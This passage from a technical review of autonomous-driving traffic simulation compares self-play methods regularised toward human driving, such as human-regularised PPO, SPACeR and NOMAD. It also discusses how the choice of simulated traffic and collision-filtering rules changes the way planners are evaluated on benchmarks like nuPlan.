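Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky applied this idea to driving in 2024 and called it human-regularised PPO. They first trained a reference policy to predict the recorded action at each step, a method known as behavioural cloning, and then kept the self-play driver close to it. According to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, this made the drivers more human-like and better at coordinating with replayed traffic. But their slow simulator limited the study to 200 scenes and 140 million steps of experience, which took five days.

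The newer study repeats the approach with 20 billion steps. The reward depends only on goals and infractions, and the study adds a forward KL penalty with a fixed weight of 0.075. The infraction rates and realism scores below are for a reference trained on 30 minutes of human driving. The distances from the log come from tests in which one car drives among replayed traffic.

| | Collisions | Off-road | Error along the road (m) | Sideways error (m) | Realism score |
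|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 1.0% | 0.2% | 13.33 | 2.39 | 0.680 |
| With human reference | 0.2% | 0.5% | 5.56 | 1.27 | 0.725 |

The human reference reduced collisions and made the driving more similar to the log. In replayed traffic, collisions that the driver caused fell from 2.1% to about 0.7%. These collisions were also less severe, as the share of them above 15 mph fell from 23% to 2%. Drivers took an average of 6.4 seconds to reach their goals, up from 3.8. Only the off-road rate got worse, rising slightly.

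Training the reference on more than 30 minutes of data did not raise the realism score. SMART still scored higher on realism, but it had a collision rate of 6.1%. Its off-road rate was 53.5% in this test, while Ahmadi and colleagues measured 15%, so the two tests probably count road departures differently.

### SPACeR: a traffic model as the reference

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the behavioural-cloning reference with CAT-K, the fine-tuned version of SMART. The reference takes the whole scene as input and assigns a probability to every possible action of each car, while the self-play driver observes only its surroundings. Both use the same 200 motion tokens, so their probabilities can be compared directly.

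SPACeR adds two terms to the task reward $r_{\text{task}}$:

$$r=r_{\text{task}}+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s),\qquad J=J_{\text{PPO}}(r)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where $s$ is the full scene and $o$ is what one driver observes. The first term rewards actions that the reference considers likely. On its own, it favours always choosing the likeliest action, like the incomplete reverse KL in the R2P2 loss. The KL term is the complete reverse divergence, so it also rewards spread.

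Consistent with this analysis, the entropy of the driver's actions fell during training with only the likelihood reward but stayed higher with only the KL term. The table shows Waymo benchmark results for different combinations.

| Training signal | Realism score | minADE₃₂ (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.70 | 14.43 |
| Goals and likelihood reward | 0.69 | 21.05 |
| Goals and KL term | 0.73 | 4.08 |
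| Infraction penalties and KL term | 0.74 | 4.73 |
| Infraction penalties, KL term and likelihood reward | 0.74 | 4.68 |

The KL term accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Replacing the goal reward with infraction penalties raised realism slightly but also increased the distance from the log. The comparison is cleaner for pedestrians and cyclists, where removing the reward for reaching the goal raised minADE from 2.07 to 2.30 m but hardly changed realism (0.729 and 0.728). Rewarding agents for reaching the logged goal can therefore lower displacement error without making their motion more realistic.

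In the main comparison, each method controlled the vehicles in 2% of the validation scenes, while pedestrians and cyclists followed their logs.

| Driver | Realism score | Speed and acceleration realism | minADE₃₂ (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 0.710 | 0.327 | 12.73 |
| Human-regularised PPO | 0.716 | 0.341 | 12.25 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 0.411 | 4.10 |
| SMART | 0.720 | 0.450 | 1.84 |
| CAT-K | 0.766 | 0.490 | 1.47 |

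SMART had a collision rate of 17% and CAT-K had one of 6%. Chang and colleagues report that SPACeR had lower collision and off-road rates than either. SPACeR also simulated scenes almost ten times as fast, and they used it to test planners.

Human-regularised PPO gained little here, but its KL weight was only 0.01, because larger values destabilised training. SPACeR could use weights of up to 1 with similar performance. The weak result may therefore be due more to the reference policy and the small weight than to regularisation itself, especially since the "pinch of human data" study obtained a much larger gain from behavioural cloning.

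SPACeR does not need a very good reference model. With one that scored only 0.636, it reached 0.732, because the task reward and self-play corrected many of that model's mistakes.

### Moving to a city without recordings

Wang and colleagues used a human reference for a different purpose, to adapt a driver to a city where nobody has recorded human driving. Their method, NOMAD, has three steps:

1. A network learns to imitate drivers in one city, such as Boston.
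2. A generator places cars and goals on a map of the new city, such as Singapore, using rough figures for speed limits and traffic density.
3. The imitation model practises there by self-play, with a forward KL penalty that keeps it close to its original behaviour.

The move from Boston to Singapore, with a KL weight of 0.08, gave these results on held-out logged scenes. A failure means the car did not reach its goal in time.

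| | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that reached their goals | 42% | 92% |
| Failures with a collision | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Failures with a road departure | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| ADE (m) | about 9 | about 7 |
| Realism score | 0.680 | about 0.765 |

All five measures improved as the driver learned Singapore's roads, but the gain in realism came from the driver staying on the road more reliably. The score for road-related features rose from about 0.55 to above 0.87, while the score for speed, acceleration and turning fell from about 0.51 to 0.42, so the driver's motion became less human-like.

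A larger KL weight gave more realistic driving but fewer successful trips, and a smaller one did the opposite. At the chosen weight the tradeoff was mild, since among the best versions saved during training, raising the success rate from 87% to 94% lowered the realism score by about 0.013.

Self-play from scratch, without human data, reached 99% success but a realism score of only about 0.65 to 0.70. The comparison with NOMAD shows that human data helps, but not whether the benefit comes from the starting network or the KL penalty, because NOMAD uses both.

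Wang and colleagues mixed drivers from separate training runs to check whether the drivers had learned conventions that work only among copies of themselves. Success and realism were practically the same as when each driver was placed with its own copies. When the surrounding cars instead replayed recorded human driving, success fell, partly because replayed cars do not respond to the tested car. Realism rose, perhaps because the tested car was reacting to human movements.

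### Can low collision rates and human likeness coexist?

These experiments show that safety and similarity to human driving can improve together. In the "pinch of human data" study, adding the human reference cut collisions by four fifths, more than halved the distance from the logged trajectories and raised realism. Drivers trained by self-play alone were already fairly safe, so most of their differences from human drivers, such as arriving too early, did not harm their safety record and could be corrected without causing more crashes.

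The remaining gap between self-play and the best imitation models also seems to come mostly from speed, acceleration and turning, and to have little to do with collisions. SPACeR's realism score was 0.025 below CAT-K's. Those three measures have a combined weight of 0.20 in the score, and SPACeR scored 0.079 lower on them, which accounts for 0.016 of the gap, or almost two thirds. A reward that does not favour early arrival might narrow the gap further.

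*TerraZero* (2026) objects that imitation losses tie self-play to the logged distribution and keep it from exploring freely. This is a drawback for a planner, which may be able to drive better than people. In simulated traffic, the losses are meant to keep behaviour close to that of humans, although the logs contain too few emergencies to show how people respond to them.

None of these studies reports MFD, CPD or another direct measure of how much the rollouts of a scene differ. SPACeR's entropy measurements come closest, but they describe single actions, and a driver can vary its acceleration at every step and still take the same route in every rollout. The realism score and minADE are not reliable measures of diversity either, since the fine-tuned versions of SMART improved on both while losing diversity.

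The way goals are chosen makes the omission more serious. When every car receives its logged destination, most of the turns are already fixed, and the remaining variety is in speed, gaps and who goes first. A developer simulating a new scene needs another source of destinations, and their frequencies determine how often cars turn. For the realism test, Gigaflow drew possible goals from the map and favoured those to which its own network assigned the highest value, which may not be the ones people choose. A fair test would draw destinations without using the logged future, then compare the spread of infraction-free rollouts with that of an imitation model.

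## Human judgement and use in testing driving software

Developers use simulated traffic mainly to test planners, so a useful metric should predict whether those tests evaluate planners correctly. Some relevant studies ask people which simulations look real, and others run the same planners among different simulated agents and compare the results.

### Asking people which traffic looks real

Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, collected preferences on 500 scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset of urban driving:

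1. CTG, the guided diffusion model of Zhong and colleagues, simulated each scene five times under a rule against collisions.
2. People watched videos of the five simulations and picked the most realistic one, or answered that none looked realistic. In that case, the recorded traffic counted as their choice.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learned to score the chosen simulation above the others.
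4. Further training adjusted CTG to earn higher scores, while keeping its original objective.

Under the reward model, people prefer simulation 1 to simulation 2 with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the simulations' scores. In 100 test scenes, the reward model lowered the share of agents with an infraction from 27.1% to 5.4% and made accelerations more like those in the recordings. It also lowered the infraction rates of two other simulators, from 31% to 23% and from 39% to 22%. When CTG had to steer cars towards set waypoints, the infraction rate fell only from 38.7% to 34.1%, and accelerations became less realistic.

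Training on human preferences reduced infractions, which suggests that people dislike simulations with collisions and road departures. This evidence is indirect because Cao and colleagues do not report how often people rejected simulations for those reasons. They also do not report the number of raters, the agreement between them or the displacement error. People did not judge the retrained simulators, so the reported gain in human preference is based on the reward model's score, which the training was meant to raise.

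Using recorded traffic as the preferred example can also teach a model to favour smooth driving over realistic driving. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback*, Tian and Goel (2025) trained a network to distinguish recorded from simulated traffic, and it relied heavily on smoothness. It gave a simulation with slightly zigzagging but human-like driving a 19% chance of being preferred, and one with smooth but unrealistic driving an 88% chance.

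Preferences between single simulations also cannot show whether a simulator has the right mix of behaviours. Suppose that at the fork, raters find going straight more realistic than turning right in 70% of comparisons. Going straight then gets a score $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$ higher. If training multiplies the weight of each rollout by $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, the share of right turns falls from the correct 30% to 16%. Raters would have to see many rollouts of the same scene to notice the change.

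### The cost of human ratings

Tian and Goel asked five people to rank 500 pairs of simulations by how realistic they looked compared with their own driving experience. The average time per pair rose with the number of agents:

| Agents in the scene | 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per pair | 0.7 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 29.4 | 42.1 |

People cannot watch two eight-second simulations in 0.7 seconds, so the raters probably judged single agents from a drawn path or an obvious early fault. Tian and Goel used 16 pairs for each of about 487,000 scenes in their training. They estimate that one person would need 633 days to rank all the pairs, which is seven seconds per pair without a break.

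Tian and Goel don't report how often raters agreed either. Even a high raw figure could mislead, because two people who guess agree half the time. Agreement on 70% of pairs, for example, would be only 40% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

To avoid the cost of human ratings, Tian and Goel inferred preferences from the logs. They sampled 64 rollouts per scene and treated the 16 closest to the log as preferred and the 16 furthest as rejected. Their distance measure compares five features: collisions, distance to the road edge, clearance, control effort and speed. Like the Waymo score, it allows for differences in timing. The table shows their results from fine-tuning a small simulator with different distance measures.

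| Preferred rollouts | Realism score | minADE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.721 | 1.398 |
| Lowest ADE | 0.714 | 1.379 |
| Closest on all five features | 0.739 | 1.413 |
| Closest on collisions only | 0.724 | 1.527 |
| Closest on progress only | 0.710 | 1.483 |
| Closest on comfort only | 0.705 | 1.581 |

Preferring rollouts with a low ADE reduced displacement error but also made the rollouts less realistic. In a separate test, Tian and Goel selected sets of 32 rollouts with different average ADEs. Realism improved as ADE fell, but only up to a point. The five-feature distance raised realism the most, partly because the Waymo score uses similar features. These comparisons measure realism by the Waymo score, so they do not show how closely human preference follows displacement error.

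Fine-tuning on a small amount of preference data, an average of half a comparison per training scene, also made the simulator less realistic. This is a reason for caution about Cao and colleagues' reward model, which learned from only 200 labelled samples, although their training method was different.

### The same planner among different agents

*MixSim* was an early attempt to measure the gap between simulation and reality. Suo, Wong and colleagues (2023) inferred each recorded driver's route from the log and trained agents to follow these routes while reacting to other traffic. They measured the gap by how closely the simulations matched the logs. On urban recordings, the agents' final error was 5.04 m, compared with 5.84 m for similar agents that were not given the routes. The logs in their highway tests came from another simulator, so those tests did not compare simulation with reality.

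In the highway tests, the ego vehicle replayed its log, braked, or followed an aggressive planner. Suo and colleagues designed the situations so that the other cars could reasonably avoid a crash. The table shows the percentage of simulated agents that collided.

| Surrounding traffic | Ego replays log | Ego brakes | Aggressive planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | | 2.92 | 2.01 |
| Rule-based, on logged paths | 2.03 | 2.14 | 2.23 |
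| One-step imitation, on logged paths | 2.78 | 4.70 | 3.99 |
| Closed-loop imitation, on logged paths | 1.41 | 1.44 | 1.88 |
| MixSim | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.42 |

Braking appears more dangerous than the aggressive planner with replayed traffic or one-step imitation, but less dangerous with the other three kinds of traffic. The differences are small and the test had only 200 scenes, but the results show how the choice of simulated agents could change how a planner is judged.

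*Scenario Dreamer* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2025) kept the planner fixed and changed only the other agents. The planner followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) in 1,000 Waymo scenes. One of the simulators, CtRL-Sim, predicts how much reward an agent will earn, and users can tilt this prediction positively to favour safe behaviour or negatively to favour collisions with the planner.

| Simulated agents | Collisions among agents | Collisions with the planner |
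|---|---|---|
| IDM | 7.2% | 5.8% |
| Trajeglish, learned | 6.4% | 7.0% |
| CtRL-Sim, positive tilting | 6.2% | 4.9% |
| CtRL-Sim, negative tilting | 10.9% | 11.9% |

The planner's collision rate more than doubled between the safest and the most hostile traffic. Trajeglish agents collided with one another less often than IDM agents did but hit the planner more often. A low collision rate among simulated agents therefore does not guarantee fewer collisions with the vehicle under test.

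In another test, *Scenario Dreamer* compared the performance of a planner trained by reinforcement learning in replayed traffic and in CtRL-Sim traffic. The performance hardly differed, which the paper cites as a sign that CtRL-Sim is realistic.

Chang and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about SPACeR from the opposite result. They tested 10 IDM planners, 10 planners that choose among sampled paths, and either 18 or 22 planners trained by self-play (the paper gives both numbers). Each planner drove separately among replayed cars, CAT-K agents and SPACeR agents. The planners' scores under replay correlated less with their scores in SPACeR traffic than with their scores in CAT-K traffic. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that SPACeR agents react more and penalise unsafe planners more realistically.

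Neither a resemblance to scores under replay nor a difference from them can be interpreted safely without an outside reference. Scores can be similar because the agents hardly react, and they can differ because the agents behave strangely. Noise also lowers a correlation. If two simulators' scores would otherwise correlate perfectly, but random variation made up half the variance of one simulator's scores, the correlation would be only 0.71. Some of Chang and colleagues' planners had also been rewarded for colliding, and a simulator that separates these from careful planners may still fail to rank two good ones.

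### Learned traffic in the nuPlan benchmark

The nuPlan platform offers a larger comparison, because many research groups have published planners for it. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 planners and the recorded human drive among IDM agents and among agents controlled by SMART. Each 15-second simulation received a nuPlan score out of 100, with a score of zero for any at-fault collision or road departure.

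On 1,090 ordinary scenes, 12 of the 13 planners scored lower in SMART traffic than in IDM traffic, and the other scored the same. Planners trained by imitation lost 5.2 points on average, and rule-based planners lost 2.0. IDM agents leave large gaps and yield early, which makes driving among them easier. But in lane changes, several planners did better in SMART traffic, because IDM agents ignore cars in neighbouring lanes.

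The planners' ranking hardly changed between the two kinds of traffic. Going by the rounded scores, only one of the 78 pairs of planners swapped places. On a set of hard scenes, two pairs did. CaRL, which was trained by reinforcement learning in closed loop, ranked first on the hard scenes in both kinds of traffic.

*nuPlan-R* replaced IDM agents with a diffusion model and reached a different result on the same hard scenes:

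| Driver | IDM, Hagedorn | SMART | IDM, *nuPlan-R* | Diffusion agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 69 | 64 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 76 | 74 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 76 | 72 | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| IDM planner (rules) | 62 | 55 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68 | 63 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 59 | 58 | 60.3 | 73.4 |

The two studies nearly agree on the IDM scores, so the learned traffic probably accounts for most of the disagreement. Diffusion Planner lost 5 points among SMART agents and gained 7 among diffusion agents. Six of the 28 pairs of planners in *nuPlan-R* swapped places on the hard scenes, but none did on the random set. The choice of traffic seems to matter little for ranking planners in ordinary driving and much more in difficult situations. The hard set also puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage, because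 it was built from the scenes in which that planner scored lowest.

The results may be opposite because the traffic departs further from the log in one simulation than in the other. In *nuPlan-R*, only the agents that interact most with the planner react, and the rest replay their recordings. This traffic suits both the recorded drive and a planner that drives like the recorded human. SMART controls all the vehicles, so they can block a path that was free in the log.

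The scoring may also contribute. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) found that some parts of the nuPlan score reward similarity to the log, which disadvantages planners that do not imitate people, even in IDM traffic. For example, if a score compares progress with the distance the human covered, a planner loses points for waiting behind a simulated car that was not in the log. This bias can be removed by changing the score, without changing the simulator.

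Hagedorn and colleagues also tested lane changes with extra cars added to the scene. In dense traffic, CaRL fell from 66 points with IDM agents to 29 with SMART agents, and the simple IDM planner became the best, with 53. Rule-based planners often declined to change lanes, while learned ones failed abruptly. Each density had only ten scenes, so one failure could change a score by up to 10 points.

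In these tests, SMART always chose its most probable token, so every simulated car in the same situation at the fork would go straight. The tests therefore could not benefit from the model's diversity. Sampling tokens would show whether diversity changes the ranking, and Hagedorn and colleagues say their software supports sampling. *Driving is a Game* has already adopted the SMART test alongside replay and IDM traffic.

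Displacement error predicts these results poorly. PDM-Closed scored 42 out of 100 for open-loop similarity to the human driver but 89 in SMART traffic, while Urban Driver scored 82 for similarity and 43 in SMART traffic. *WorldOcc* (2026) compared nine planner variants and found a correlation of only 0.14 between open-loop ADE and closed-loop score. With so few variants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this figure alone cannot rule out a fairly strong relationship.

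### Missing road results

None of these studies tested the same planners on real roads to see which simulator ranked them correctly. Hagedorn and colleagues argue that SMART narrows the gap to reality because its ADE is 0.75 m, compared with 9.60 m for IDM, and its realism score is 0.76, compared with 0.62. These figures are evidence that SMART resembles the logs, but not that this resemblance leads to correct judgements of planners.

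A road comparison would need several planners, since a simulator that ranked three at random would get the order right one time in six. It would also need to measure events more common than crashes, such as hard braking or interventions by a safety driver, because crashes are too rare to distinguish good planners within a reasonable driving distance.

### Who caused the collision?

Simulated cars can crash because of the planner or for unrelated reasons. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 simulations. In 20, the planner is at fault for hitting another car. In 10, it cuts in and forces another car to swerve into a third. In 50, simulated cars crash into one another for reasons unrelated to the planner. The planner is therefore responsible for collisions in 30 simulations, or 3%.

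| Rule | Simulations kept | Failures counted | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every collision | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% |
| Discard every simulation with a collision | 920 | 0 | 0% |
| Discard only collisions between other cars | 940 | 20 | 2.1% |

Discarding every collision gives this planner a perfect collision record, as it would any planner, however often it crashed. Discarding only collisions between other cars still hides the ones the planner caused.

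Retrying collisions during a simulation has a similar effect. Suppose the planner pulls out in front of another car in 1% of simulations, and a realistic driver avoids the crash 60% of the time. The true collision rate is 0.4%. If the simulator gives the other driver five independent attempts, a crash occurs only when all five fail, and the rate drops to 0.01%, even though the planner pulls out just as often and a real driver would get only one attempt.

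A fairer test runs a reference planner from the same starting points, without filtering. If the reference planner causes no collisions and the traffic crashes by itself equally often, both tests include the 50 unrelated crashes, and the difference between their totals is the 30 that the tested planner caused. If traffic reacts to the planner, the individual crashes will not match, but the difference between the averages is still a valid estimate of the planner's effect in that simulator.

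### Regression tests and tests of rare dangers

After changing a planner, developers run regression tests to check that it has not become worse. Crashes caused by the simulated traffic make a decline harder to detect. Suppose two versions' collision rates differ by 0.1 percentage points, and a developer wants this difference to be twice its standard error. If both rates are near 2.5%, mostly because of faulty traffic, each version needs about 195,000 independent simulations. If both are near 0.1%, each version needs about 8,000.

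For this purpose, the most important infraction rate is how often simulated agents hit a competent planner without good reason. *nuPlan-R* measured this separately from collisions among the agents, with Diffusion Planner driving the ego vehicle:

| Surrounding traffic | Collisions among agents | Collisions with the ego vehicle | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.40% | 1.53% | 0.988 |
| IDM | 0.17% | 2.33% | 0.841 |
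| Diffusion, non-reactive | 0.68% | 8.92% | 0.979 |
| *nuPlan-R* agents | 0.44% | 1.45% | 0.987 |

IDM agents had the fewest collisions with one another but hit the ego vehicle more often than the *nuPlan-R* agents did. The diversity column measures how much trajectory shapes vary. The non-reactive diffusion agents were almost as diverse as recorded traffic, but they would be useless for a regression test.

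A test of rare dangers needs traffic that creates conflicts. Suppose a driver runs a red light in front of the planner once in 10,000 simulations, and the planner crashes half the time. A developer would need about a million simulations to observe 100 such encounters. If the developer makes these encounters a thousand times as common, 1,000 simulations are enough. About 5% of those simulations end in a crash, and dividing that rate by 1,000 gives the original crash rate of 0.005%. This correction requires an estimate of how often people run red lights, and it cannot account for behaviour that the simulator no longer produces.

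*Diverse Human Driving Vehicle Simulation in Background Traffic for Autonomous Driving Tests* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) creates unusual drivers by distorting what each simulated driver perceives. An aggressive driver, for example, perceives the car ahead as further away than it is. A language model chooses distortions to fit a described style, and an existing driving model then acts on the distorted scene. In the CARLA simulator, surrounding a planner called InterFuser with aggressive drivers cut its driving score by 54.5%, and distracted drivers cut it by 35.4%. The method exposed up to 68% more failures than ordinary traffic. Because the driving styles were not learned from recordings, the results help to find a planner's weaknesses but not to estimate how often it will crash.

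A conflict is informative only if a good planner could avoid the crash. MixSim searched for dangerous situations by changing other drivers' routes and caused the planner to collide in 26.5% of attempts. A search that could move cars almost freely caused collisions in 43.7%, but the cars' accelerations and paths were much less realistic. MixSim may therefore be the better test despite its lower success rate. Removing all collisions from a test of rare dangers would discard some of the failures that the test is meant to find.
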